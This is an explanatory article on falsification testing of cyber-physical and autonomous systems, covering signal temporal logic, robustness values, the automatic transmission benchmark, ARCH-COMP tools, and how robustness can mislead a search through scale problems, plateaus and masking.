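# Falsification as a Testing Strategy for Cyber-Physical and Autonomous Systems

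## What is falsification, and what does it test?

Falsification is a method of testing a machine by searching for a way to make it fail. A tester writes down a requirement, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian", and a program searches, usually in simulation, for circumstances in which the machine violates it. Engineers apply the method to cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical parts interact over time, such as cars, aircraft, robots and pacemakers. A successful search gives them a specific failing run that they can replay and analyze. An unsuccessful search gives them much less information, because the system may still fail in circumstances the program didn't try. Philosophers of science had already made the same point about theories, which can pass many tests and still be false.

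### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the one whose behaviour the tester is checking, such as the software that drives a car. Its *environment* is everything it interacts with, such as the road, other drivers, pedestrians and the weather. A *disturbance* is anything the tester may vary to provoke a failure. The Stanford AI Lab's examples include sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and weather conditions.

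Disturbances normally come in sequences. For example, a pedestrian hesitates, then steps out, and half a second later a sensor misreads the distance. None of these events would necessarily cause a collision without the others. This is a large part of why the search is hard, since even ten options at each of 50 time steps would give 10^50 possible sequences.

A *simulator* takes a sequence of disturbances and computes the resulting *run*, which is the state of the car and everything around it at each moment. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) hold the system and its environment fixed, so the disturbances alone determine the run.

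The *specification* is the requirement that a run must satisfy, and the *verdict* is whether it did. Plain English is too imprecise for a program to check, so testers usually write specifications in a formal language, most often signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing how signals behave over time. In one example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Aircraft that pass 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically satisfy this specification, but they would violate it if the vertical distance were 90 feet.

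A specification often covers more than the system under test. The one in the aircraft example constrains the distance between two aircraft, only one of which may carry the software being tested. Similarly, whether a car obeys a rule against hitting pedestrians also depends on how the pedestrians move. The tester therefore has to simulate the system and its environment together.

This kind of test cannot falsify some requirements, such as "the car eventually arrives," because however long a run lasts without an arrival, the car might still arrive later. If the requirement has a deadline, such as coming within 10 feet of the goal within 100 seconds, a 100-second run is enough to show whether the car met it.

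### Why testers treat the system as a black box

Formal verification tries to prove that a system has no failures, rather than searching for them. It represents the system as a mathematical model and reasons about every run the model allows. When it succeeds, it produces either a failure or a proof that none exists. Such a proof, when available, is preferable to many passed tests.

Engineers usually can't prove that a system will behave correctly in every possible run. Reasoning about all runs takes a great deal of computation as systems grow, and for many practical systems the verification problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026, *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*). Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues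 judge networks with millions or billions of weights generally too large for this. These networks are also the components that most need checking. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, note that controllers built from neural networks often lack certification and can behave unpredictably.

So testers fall back on treating the system as a *black box*, which means they run it and observe what it does without using its internals. The internals may be secret, or they may be open to inspection but too complicated to help. Black-box testing can work with very little access. The Stanford AI Lab describes a search that found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system even though the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled only the seed of its random number generator. This arrangement suits a manufacturer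 who wants outside testing without exposing the design.

The price is the guarantee. A black-box test samples some runs and is silent about the rest.

### The definition, and what a counterexample refutes

Write x for a sequence of disturbances, f(x) for the run that the simulator computes from it, and ψ for the specification, understood as the set of acceptable runs. Corso and colleagues then define falsification as the task of finding

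x such that f(x) ∉ ψ,

that is, disturbances whose run falls outside the acceptable set. Such an x, together with its run, is a *counterexample*, and a program that searches for one is a *falsifier*.

Any x within the permitted range counts as a counterexample if it leads to a violation of the specification, however unlikely x is in operation and however small the violation. Two related tasks also need a *disturbance model*, a probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance is in operation. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the counterexample with the highest probability density under that model. Failure probability estimation estimates the probability that a run drawn from the model violates the specification.

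Falsification shares its name and logic with Karl Popper's account of science. As CCCOnline's *8.6 Falsification* explains, Popper held that no number of confirming cases gives knowledge that a hypothesis is true, while a single contrary observation can refute it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly remarked that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. In the same way, one counterexample refutes the claim that a system never violates its specification, but a million passing tests don't prove it, because when disturbances vary continuously there are always infinitely many that nobody has tried.

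A counterexample refutes only a claim about a particular simulated system, under a particular specification, for the range of disturbances the tester chose to permit. Within those limits it is very strong evidence, because anyone with the simulator can run it on the same x and check the result.

In ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification and testing tools, falsification contestants submit the inputs that they say cause failures, and a separate program reruns them. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that the program checks that the inputs lie in the permitted range, that the verdict is right, and that the verdict agrees with any reported margin of failure. One engine benchmark requires a throttle angle strictly below 61.2 degrees, and the program rejected some counterexamples because their files gave exactly 61.2. The real inputs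 had been slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up.

### A running example: the automatic transmission

The Automatic Transmission model, a small ARCH-COMP benchmark, simulates a car whose controller picks one of four gears. It takes two inputs over time, the throttle (from 0 to 100) and the brake (from 0 to 325), and computes the car's speed, the engine's speed and the gear. The car always starts at rest, so a tester can vary only the throttle and the brake, which are the disturbances in this example.

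The requirement known as AT1 is that the car's speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. In STL this reads

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120),

where G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment in the interval. (Khandait and colleagues write "below 120" instead, which makes a difference only to a run that peaks at exactly 120.)

A falsifier needs a finite list of numbers to search over, but a throttle signal has a value at each of infinitely many instants between 0 and 50 seconds. The usual remedy is to set the signal's value at a few *control points* and fill in the rest by a rule. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven evenly spaced control points for the throttle, about 8.3 seconds apart, and three for the brake, at 0, 25 and 50 seconds. A smooth curve through the points supplies the values in between. Each candidate test is then a list of ten numbers, seven between 0 and 100 for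 the throttle and three between 0 and 325 for the brake, and the falsifier searches this ten-dimensional box for a counterexample.

Two such lists, both with the brake at zero throughout, show how close a pass and a failure can be:

| Throttle at the seven control points | Highest speed in the first 20 seconds | Verdict on AT1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | satisfied |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | violated |

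In the first run, the driver starts to ease off after about 17 seconds, which is just enough to keep the car from passing 120 until shortly after the 20-second mark. AT1 no longer applies by then, so the run passes.

Trying every combination of eleven evenly spaced values for each of the ten numbers would take 11^10 simulations, about 26 billion, or some 82 years at ten simulations a second. Random guessing does badly too. In the competition, ten random searches of 1,500 simulations each, 15,000 in total, never violated AT1, although a driver can violate it by holding the pedal to the floor. A person would guess this at once from the word "throttle", but a program that receives only ten unnamed numbers has to find it by searching.

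AT1 is an exercise, and a car that exceeds 120 at full throttle has no obvious defect. The exercise is useful because its counterexamples are easy to understand and random testing rarely finds them.

The choice of control points is part of the test because it limits which failures a search can find. A search with one brake point every 25 seconds can't find a failure that requires two quick presses of the brake a second apart. Restricting the inputs can make failures much harder or much easier to find. ARCH-COMP runs its transmission benchmark with the same car and requirements under two sets of rules. One leaves the shape of the input signals to the participants, and the other holds each input constant between jumps at least five seconds apart. One requirement is that the car, once it shifts into fourth gear, stays there for 2.5 seconds. Random sampling violated it in only three of ten searches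 under the free rules, after 932 simulations on average, but in all ten under the constrained rules, after about 48. For the same requirement on second gear, violations were easier to find under the free rules, taking about 4 simulations compared with 74 under the constrained ones.

### How the field developed

A true-or-false verdict gives a search little guidance on which test to vary next. A car that misses a pedestrian by a centimetre and one that misses by the width of a street both pass. Modern falsification grew out of attempts to replace the verdict with a number, now called *robustness*, that is positive when the specification holds and negative when it fails.

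The first steps came from work on specifications and had little to do with testing. *A Robust Interpretation of Duration Calculus* (Fränzle and Hansen, 2005) addressed specifications whose truth depended on exact constants, such as the precise length of a steering rod, even though nothing can be built to an exact length. It gave each formula in a logic for timing requirements a number whose sign showed whether the formula held and whose size showed how far its constants could shift before its truth value changed.

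In 2006, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas instead asked how far the *signal* could shift. Their fuller account, *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), shows two signals that satisfy the same requirement: a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. A little noise is enough to make the second signal fail, but a true-or-false result doesn't show that it only barely passed. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler defined a corresponding measure for STL in 2010.

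Donzé's Breach, a toolbox for the engineering software Matlab, followed almost immediately, in 2010. According to Verimag, its home laboratory, Breach can both check recorded data against STL requirements and search for inputs that violate them. The next year, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented a second Matlab toolbox in *S-TaLiRo*. They built it to search for the runs with the lowest robustness in models written in Simulink, Matlab's block-diagram language. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) found in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a search guided by robustness falsified requirements more consistently than uniform random sampling.

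ARCH-COMP has compared falsifiers every year since 2017 on a shared set of models, which now includes the transmission, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Eight tools took part in 2026, and one of them used a large language model to propose the inputs.

The subject is also getting its own textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, a 442-page book that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026. According to Penguin Random House's description, it starts with how to formulate a validation problem, then covers falsification and failure probability before formal methods.

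## How does a robustness value show how close a test came to failing?

The 15,000 random tests of AT1 all passed, so their verdicts gave no hint of which inputs were worth varying next.

Robustness can guide the search for a failure because it falls as a run gets closer to failing. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues describe this search as hill climbing in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018). The program keeps generating inputs in the direction that lowers robustness, with the aim of eventually reaching a negative value. Fixed rules define robustness for any given specification, so nobody has to invent a new measure for each requirement.

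### Writing a requirement in signal temporal logic

An STL formula is built from *atomic conditions*, which are comparisons such as speed ≤ 120 that are true or false at a single moment. Each has the form h(s(t)) ≥ 0, where s(t) is the state of the run at time t and the function h turns that state into a number. For speed ≤ 120, h is 120 − speed. "Not", "and" and "or" combine conditions in the usual way, and three more operators deal with time.

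"Always", written G, requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, as in AT1. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold at least once in the interval. For example, the requirement to get less than 10 feet from the goal within 100 seconds is written F[0,100] (distance < 10).

"Until", written U, joins two conditions. The formula A U[a,b] B requires B to be true at some time between a and b, and A to hold until then. For example, a rule might require a car to get at least 200 metres past a school within 60 seconds, and to keep its speed at or below 30 until it does. A car that parks outside the school breaks this rule even if it never exceeds 30.

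Time intervals are measured from the moment at which the formula is evaluated, so one operator can be placed inside another. In a competition benchmark with five cars in a row, one requirement is G[0,70] F[0,30] (gap ≥ 15), where the gap is the distance between the last two cars. This means that for every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap must be at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds.

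### The rules for computing robustness

Each way of building a formula has a matching rule for computing its robustness, so a program can start with the atomic conditions and work outwards. These are the standard rules, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give them:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(s(t)) ≥ 0 | h(s(t)), the signed margin |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign changed |
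| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A, over [a,b] | the lowest value of A between t + a and t + b |
| eventually A, over [a,b] | the highest value of A between t + a and t + b |
| A until B, over [a,b] | for each moment in the interval, the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value up to then; the result is the highest of these |

A requirement that joins two conditions with "and" fails if either condition fails, so its margin is the smaller of the two conditions' margins. If they are joined with "or", the requirement fails only when both fail, so its margin is the larger one. "Always" works like an "and" over every moment in the interval, and "eventually" works like an "or".

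To illustrate the rule for "until", suppose the car near the school reaches its top speed of 26 early on and is 210 metres past the school when the 60 seconds run out. At that moment the distance margin is 10 and the lowest speed margin so far is 4, so the smaller value is 4. No earlier moment gives a higher value, so the robustness is 4.

Writing ρ(ψ, s) for the robustness of a specification ψ on a run s, evaluated from the start of the run, falsification becomes the problem

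minimise ρ(ψ, f(x)) over the permitted disturbances x,

where f(x) is again the run that the simulator computes from x. The program doesn't have to find the true minimum. It can stop at the first negative value, because the run that produced it is already a counterexample.

For AT1, the rules give the lowest value of 120 − speed during the first 20 seconds, which is 120 minus the car's highest speed in that time. The run that eased off the throttle peaked at 119.6 and has a robustness of about +0.42. The run at full throttle reached 120.2 and has a robustness of about −0.21. A run that peaked at 90 would score 30, and one that peaked at 110 would score 10. Both would pass, but a program can use the scores to pick the second run's inputs as the better starting point for finding a failure.

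The rules also give a robustness value for each of Fainekos and Pappas's two signals, which must rise above 10 within two time units if they drop below −10. Because "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the value at each moment is the larger of two margins: how far the signal is above −10 now, and how far above 10 it gets in the next two time units. The robustness is the lowest of these values over the whole signal. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America give a robustness of 5 for one signal and 0.5 for the other.

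### The aircraft rule, worked through

The requirement that keeps two aircraft apart uses most of these rules at once. In STL it is

G not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100),

where d_h is the horizontal separation and d_v the vertical separation, both in feet.

Take a moment when the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically. The condition d_h < 500 is true by 50 feet, so its value is 50. The condition d_v < 100 is false by 80 feet, so its value is −80. The "and" takes the smaller value, −80, and the "not" changes its sign, which gives 80. A shorter route to the same answer is to notice that the aircraft are safe if either separation is large enough, and take the larger of the two safety margins:

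max(450 − 500, 180 − 100) = max(−50, 80) = 80.

The aircraft are too close horizontally, but their vertical separation exceeds the limit by 80 feet. Other moments work the same way:

| Horizontal separation | Vertical separation | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Value at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 1,500 | −50 | 1,500 |
| 450 | 180 | −50 | 80 | 80 |
| 400 | 150 | −100 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 | 90 | −100 | −10 | −10 |

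"Always" then takes the lowest value over the whole encounter. If the record contained only the first three rows, the encounter's robustness would be 50. Adding the fourth row would lower it to −10, and greater separation at other moments could not raise it.

### What the value guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that the sign of a nonzero robustness value always matches the verdict. Their proof is for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL.

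A robustness value of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the test passed or failed, because it measures the distance to a boundary but not whether the boundary itself is allowed. If a car's speed peaks at exactly 120, its robustness is zero whether AT1 requires "at most 120" or "below 120", although the car satisfies the first version and violates the second.

Fainekos and Pappas also proved that a signal has the same verdict as a recorded run if the largest gap between them at any moment is smaller than the size of the run's robustness value. For example, if a run has a robustness of 0.42 for AT1, any speed trace that stays less than 0.42 from the recorded one throughout also satisfies the requirement. The result holds for failures too, so a run with a robustness of −0.21 would still fail if every speed in it were 0.2 lower.

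To see why, suppose that every value in a signal changes by at most δ. The score of an atomic condition is a distance to a boundary, so it also changes by at most δ. Negating a score doesn't affect the size of that change. If two scores each change by at most δ, so does their minimum. For example, if scores of 3 and 5 each change by at most 1, their minimum stays between 2 and 4. The same is true of a maximum, and of the lowest or highest value over an interval. Repeating this argument from the atomic conditions outwards shows that the robustness of the whole formula changes by at most δ. If δ is less than the absolute value of the original robustness, the new robustness must have the same sign.

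The argument needs each atomic score to be a real distance. A tester could write AT1's condition as 1,200 − 10 × speed ≥ 0, which allows exactly the same speeds, and the near miss would then score 4.2 instead of 0.42. The car would be no safer. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove a general version of the result that allows for this:

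|ρ(ψ, s) − ρ(ψ, s′)| ≤ L × (the largest gap between s and s′),

where L depends on how quickly the atomic scores change as the signal changes. For the usual form of AT1, L is 1. For the rewritten form it is 10, and dividing 4.2 by 10 gives back the tolerance of 0.42.

A small shift in timing also matters, because the distance compares the two signals moment by moment. In the near miss on AT1, the car passed 120 shortly after the 20-second mark. A car that reached the same speeds slightly sooner would violate the requirement. The two graphs might look almost identical, but at 20 seconds they would differ by more than 0.42, so the guarantee doesn't cover this change.

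Simulators record a signal only at separate instants, so Fainekos and Pappas use the margin to account for what happens in between. If the signal can't move further than the margin between one sample and the next, and the samples are close enough together for the specification's time limits, then a pass on the samples is also a pass for the continuous signal. The transmission benchmark samples the signal every hundredth of a second, so a recorded margin of 0.42 is enough for AT1 as long as the car's speed can't rise by 0.42 in that time.

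Tools that check a signal at fewer points can get the verdict wrong. Khandait and colleagues report that the competition's checking program couldn't confirm some counterexamples from FalCAuN, a tool that turns signals into strings of symbols at fixed intervals, which were five seconds long in the five-car benchmark. A condition that has to hold "eventually" may come true only between two observed points, and the tool would report a failure that didn't occur.

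### When the value understates the margin

The true margin of a run, known as its *robustness degree*, is its distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) explains it as the amount of noise someone could add to a signal before its verdict changed. Computing this distance directly would mean comparing the run with every signal with the opposite verdict, which is rarely practical. The value from the rules is never larger in size than the robustness degree, so it is a safe estimate, but it can be too small.

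For example, two aircraft might be 550 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically. The rules give a robustness value of max(50, 80) = 80 feet. But to reach the forbidden region, the aircraft have to lose both 50 feet of horizontal and 80 feet of vertical separation, a straight-line distance of √(50² + 80²), or about 94 feet. The robustness value is smaller because the rule for "or" uses only the larger margin.

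Fainekos and Pappas give the extreme case of a specification that requires a signal to be either at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment. Every possible signal satisfies it, so no amount of noise could cause a violation, and the robustness degree is infinite. But for a signal that stays at 0, both halves of the "or" score 0, so the whole formula also scores 0.

They also identify cases in which the estimate is exact, such as when a satisfied formula uses only atomic conditions, "and" and "always". AT1 has this form, so its +0.42 is the car's true margin. The aircraft rule contains a hidden "or", so its value may be too low.

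### Why the margin applies to outputs and not inputs

All of these guarantees apply to the simulator's output signals, such as the car's speed. They don't show how far the throttle or any other disturbance can change before the system fails. In the two AT1 runs, the inputs differ by the full range of the throttle at four of the seven control points, but the highest speeds in the first 20 seconds differ by only about 0.6. In another system, a tiny change in a sensor reading might make the controller decide differently and change the whole run.

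Fainekos and Pappas point out that if engineers can show by other means that a range of disturbances moves the output by less than δ, and the robustness is greater than δ, then the system satisfies the specification for every disturbance in that range. Showing this bound on the output requires knowledge of how the system responds to disturbances, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

Das and colleagues calculate this tolerance directly, for systems whose equations they know. They call it *resilience*, the largest disturbance under which the system is certain to satisfy its specification. In one example, a self-driving car and a fire truck approach an intersection at right angles and must stay at least 3 metres apart for 10 seconds. The robustness of a run would be the closest distance between them, in metres, minus 3. The resilience is a speed, because the disturbance acts on the car's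 velocity. They calculated that the car could tolerate disturbances of up to about 2.09 metres per second, and in a simulation with a disturbance of 3 metres per second, it hit the truck.

Even when the equations are available, the result of this calculation can depend heavily on the method. Das and colleagues also studied an electric motor whose current and speed had to stay within a safe region for 20 seconds. Their method guaranteed a tolerance of 0.2089. An older method of bounding the same motor's response guaranteed only about 0.0000000002, which is correct but too small to be useful.

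### Miss distance and other hand-made measures

Other numbers besides robustness can guide a search. Corso and colleagues describe *miss distance*, the distance between two vehicles at their closest point, as a common choice for simple requirements such as avoiding collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses it to look for near mid-air collisions that an aircraft collision avoidance system fails to prevent. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision by the same 500- and 100-foot limits as the aircraft rule.

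Miss distance doesn't match the rule exactly, although it is easy to compute and usually falls as an encounter becomes more dangerous. If one aircraft passes 110 feet directly above another, the pair satisfies the rule, with a robustness value of 10. A pair that passes 490 feet apart horizontally and 95 feet apart vertically violates the rule, with a value of −5, even though its miss distance is larger, at about 499 feet. Any minimum miss distance that accepts the first encounter would therefore also accept the second.

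A search can still use miss distance if something else decides whether a run failed. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a method in which the simulator reports separately whether the failure occurred. Miss distance affects the search's score only when a run ends without a failure, and any measure of closeness to the event can serve as the miss distance. Miss distance also has one advantage over robustness because it responds to both separations. When two aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically, robustness under the aircraft rule is 80. If the horizontal separation shrinks to zero, robustness stays at 80, while the miss distance drops from 485 feet to 180.

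Other hand-made measures draw on what an engineer knows about the system. ATheNA, one of the competition's tools, combines robustness with a score that its developers write for each requirement. For AT1, the hand-written score favours a high throttle for the first 17 seconds and a light brake for the first 25, and it makes up 60% of the total. That score nearly describes an input that violates AT1, yet Khandait and colleagues report that ATheNA found no violation in its ten searches. Few inputs violate the requirement, since even full throttle exceeds the limit by only about 0.2.

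ATheNA's developers gave robustness no weight when testing the requirement that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. They instead wrote a score that steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. With this score, ATheNA found violations in five of ten searches, while random sampling found them in one of ten. But the developers had to reverse-engineer the models to write such scores, which isn't possible when the tester can't see inside the system. Robustness needs only the specification and the output, though it can mislead a search, especially when a formula mixes quantities on very different scales.

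### Finding the moment that fixed the value

Because the rules repeatedly take a lowest or highest value, the final number usually comes from a single moment in the run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this the *critical time* and compute it alongside the robustness. For an atomic condition, it is the moment when the program evaluates the condition. "Not" leaves the critical time unchanged. "And" takes the critical time of the part with the lower value. "Always" uses the moment when the formula inside it has its lowest value, and "eventually" uses the moment when it has its highest. If several moments tie, their program takes the earliest.

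When one operator is nested inside another, the critical time comes from the inner one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with the formula G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0), which requires that at every moment of the first 10 seconds, x is at least 0 at some point between one and three seconds later. In their example, the inner formula has its lowest value at 2 seconds. That value depends on the signal between 3 and 5 seconds, which is highest at 3 seconds, at 0.6, so the critical time is 3 seconds rather than 2. Lowering the signal slightly at that point reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

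In both AT1 runs the critical time is 20 seconds, because the car reaches its highest speed within the time limit just as the limit expires. In the aircraft encounter with a robustness of 50, the critical time is when the aircraft are 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically. An engineer who wants to know why a run nearly failed can look directly at that moment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the same information to the language model that proposes their next test, telling it that the score of 0.419 came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

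The inputs that caused the problem usually came before the critical time. Pressing the throttle at 19.9 seconds would have almost no effect on the speed at 20 seconds, which depends on everything the driver did from the start. Working out which inputs were responsible, and when, is a harder problem, and knowing the critical time isn't enough to solve it.

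## When does the robustness value mislead the search?

The sign of a nonzero robustness value always shows correctly whether a run failed. But a search also uses the value to rank the runs that passed, and this ranking may not guide it toward a failure. Sometimes the value falls as the search moves away from the inputs that cause a failure. In other cases the value is the same almost everywhere, so it gives the search no direction.

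### Quantities on different scales

The transmission requirement AT6a says that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, the car has to reach 35 within those 4 seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for all 30.

As with any "if A then B" requirement, the robustness is the larger of two margins:

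max(highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest road speed in the first 4 seconds).

If the engine peaks at 4,500 rpm and the car at 30, this gives max(1,500, 5) = 1,500. Some other runs show what a search would make of the score:

| Highest engine speed | Highest road speed, first 4 seconds | Engine margin | Road speed margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 30 | 1,500 | 5 | 1,500 |
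| 3,600 | 36 | 600 | −1 | 600 |
| 3,400 | 10 | 400 | 25 | 400 |
| 2,900 | 36 | −100 | −1 | −1 |

The run at 3,600 rpm is already fast enough and only needs a lower engine speed, but it scores worse than the run at 3,400 rpm, in which the car was going only 10. Easing off the throttle lowers both speeds, so a search that follows the score is likely to end up with slow cars. When the car peaks at 30, its speed doesn't affect the score until the engine's peak drops below 3,005 rpm.

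Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the *scale problem* in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. The obvious remedy is *normalisation*, dividing each margin by a typical size for that quantity. Dividing AT6a's margins by their limits turns 1,500 and 5 into 0.50 and 0.14. Engine speed still determines the first run's score, but road speed now starts to matter at about 3,430 rpm.

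Normalisation can also make the search worse. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini studied a requirement that the car's speed stay below 135 and its engine speed below 4,780 rpm. When they multiplied the car's speed and its limit by 10, which made the two quantities similar in size, the toolbox Breach went from 10 successes in 30 attempts to none. The engine in this model never reaches 4,780 rpm, so only the car's speed can violate the requirement. The robustness of the whole requirement is the smaller of the two margins, and enlarging the car's speed margin meant that the engine's was more often the smaller one. Breach then used its simulations to search for an engine speed that the model can't reach. The best scaling depends on which condition can fail, and a tester usually doesn't know that in advance.

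Their own method never compares the two margins. It treats the conditions like two slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem known as the *multi-armed bandit*. In each round the program picks one condition and tries to lower that condition's margin alone. Its reward is the fraction by which the margin has fallen so far, so a drop from 60 to 15 earns 0.75 in any units. The program favours the condition with the higher reward but occasionally tries the other. Changing the units then made little difference:

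| Speed multiplied by | Breach, successes in 30 | Bandit method, successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 29 |

The bandit method did not always beat Breach. On the hardest version of one fuel-control requirement, in its original units, it succeeded 5 times in 30, while Breach succeeded 6 times.

ForeSee, one of the competition's tools, applies a similar idea to formulas with many parts. Khandait and colleagues describe its score, *QB-robustness*, as a combination of ordinary robustness and true-or-false verdicts. ForeSee picks one part of the formula to score numerically and checks only whether the other parts are true. In an "or", the chosen part's margin becomes the score if the other part is false, but is ignored if the other part is true, because the whole "or" then passes regardless.

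Suppose ForeSee chooses the engine half of AT6a. The runs at 30 and 10 pass because the car obeyed the speed limit. The run at 3,600 rpm scores 600, and the search can now lower the engine speed from there. If a change also slows the car to below 35, the lower engine speed doesn't improve the run's score.

The sign of the robustness value still shows whether a run passes, but for many passing runs the value no longer helps guide the search. Choosing the wrong part of the specification can therefore waste simulations, so ForeSee tries different parts and returns more often to those that lower the value.

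AT6b is a related requirement with a speed limit of 50 over 8 seconds. In the 2026 competition, under the constrained input rules, ForeSee and random sampling each found a violation of it in all ten searches, but random sampling needed nearly twice as many simulations on average. ARIsTEO, which follows ordinary robustness, found a violation in four searches. The scale problem may not be the only reason, because ARIsTEO searches on an approximate copy of the model.

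### Plateaus

Some requirements concern quantities that can't change gradually, such as which gear a car is in. An example is the rule that a car must stay in a gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it.

If a program scores "the car is in first gear" as +1 when true and −1 when false, the whole requirement can also score only +1 or −1, because the rules for robustness only flip signs and take the lowest or highest value. The score then carries no more information than a true-or-false verdict. For example, if the car must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds, leaving after 2.6 seconds and leaving after 20 seconds both score +1, although the first is only a tenth of a second from failing. A search on such a *plateau* has no slope to follow and does no better than guessing until it happens to hit a failure.

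Counting the gears between the car's current gear and first doesn't help much, because a car in fourth isn't necessarily further from a badly timed shift than a car in second.

A better remedy is to measure time. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini mention versions of robustness that account for how long before its deadline a required event occurs. A similar score for the gear requirement could measure how long the car stayed in first gear beyond the required 2.5 seconds. The two cars would then score 0.1 and 17.5, and the search could use these scores to choose which one to work on.

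The score can also change abruptly at the edge of a plateau. For example, a tiny change in the throttle may cause an extra gear shift and move the score from +1 to −1. This causes problems for methods that predict the score at untried inputs by assuming that it varies smoothly. Khandait and colleagues describe one response, an algorithm called Part-X, which divides the inputs into regions and estimates the score separately in each, so it has to assume smooth variation only over small areas. Its estimates still don't show which part of a flat region is closest to a failure.

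### Masking

Taking a minimum or maximum also discards most of a run. For example, two AT1 runs in which the car's speed peaks at 110 both score 10, even if the car reaches that speed well before the 20-second deadline in one run, after which the driver brakes, and only at the deadline in the other. The first run is a much better place to start, since releasing the brake might be enough to take the car past 120.

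Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, call this *masking*. They study programs that monitor a system as it runs and report the best robustness the system could still achieve. In their example, a vehicle must keep its speed below 10 for 100 time units. It first breaks the limit at time 20 and is 5 over by time 30, when the reported value reaches −5. The vehicle then slows down, obeys the limit from time 35, and breaks it again between 40 and 45. The reported value stays at −5 through both the recovery and the second violation.

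One way to keep more of the run is to replace the minimum with a *smooth minimum*, such as

−(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ)),

where a₁ to aₙ are the margins at the recorded moments and k sets how sharply the formula favours the lowest. With k = 1, margins of 5 and 6 give about 4.69, so raising either one raises the score. With margins of 5 and 50, the result is almost exactly 5.

The smooth minimum can be lower than the true one by as much as ln(n)/k, so a run can pass and still score below zero. AT1 covers 2,001 recorded moments, so the error can be as large as 7.6/k. k has to be above 18 to guarantee that the near miss with a robustness of +0.42 still counts as a pass. But at that setting, a moment whose margin is 0.25 above the lowest has only about a ninetieth of the lowest moment's weight, so most of the run again has little effect on the score.

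*Cumulative* scores sum or average the margins over time. They distinguish a brief approach to the limit from a long one, but a plain average can be positive even when the run violates the requirement. If a car averages 70 and peaks at 121, its average margin for AT1 is 50 even though it broke the requirement. Averaging only the negative margins, whenever there are any, keeps the sign correct, but the size of the result then no longer shows how much noise would change the verdict.

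A tester can avoid the wrong verdicts by using the smooth score to guide the search and ordinary robustness to decide whether a run failed. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the smooth variants as suited to methods that follow gradients, but a black-box simulator usually doesn't supply gradients, so smoothness matters less in falsification than elsewhere. They also point out that the critical time would need a new definition, since the score would no longer come from a single moment.

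Zhang, An and colleagues instead keep the minimum and maximum but calculate a separate *causation distance* for each moment, which measures how far the signal at that moment is from contributing to a violation. For a simple speed limit, this is just the margin at that moment, so it becomes positive again when the vehicle drops below the limit and negative when the vehicle exceeds it a second time. In a harder example, a vehicle whose speed exceeds 10 has to start slowing down within 5 time units. The vehicle is late, and its causation distance at time 30 is −3. By time 35 it is braking, and the distance is +5. This method loses no information, because the lowest causation distance so far equals the value that the older programs report.

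CRLFal, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, uses this number to guide falsification by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. According to Khandait and colleagues, a neural network chooses the next piece of the input, the simulator runs it, and the program calculates a reward from the causation distance of the run so far. The network therefore gets feedback on each piece of throttle and brake, whereas a search guided by ordinary robustness gets only one number, at the end of the run.

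CRLFal violated AT6a in all ten searches after an average of about 34 simulations, compared with 157 for random sampling under the same rules. The competition compared whole tools, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the neural network.

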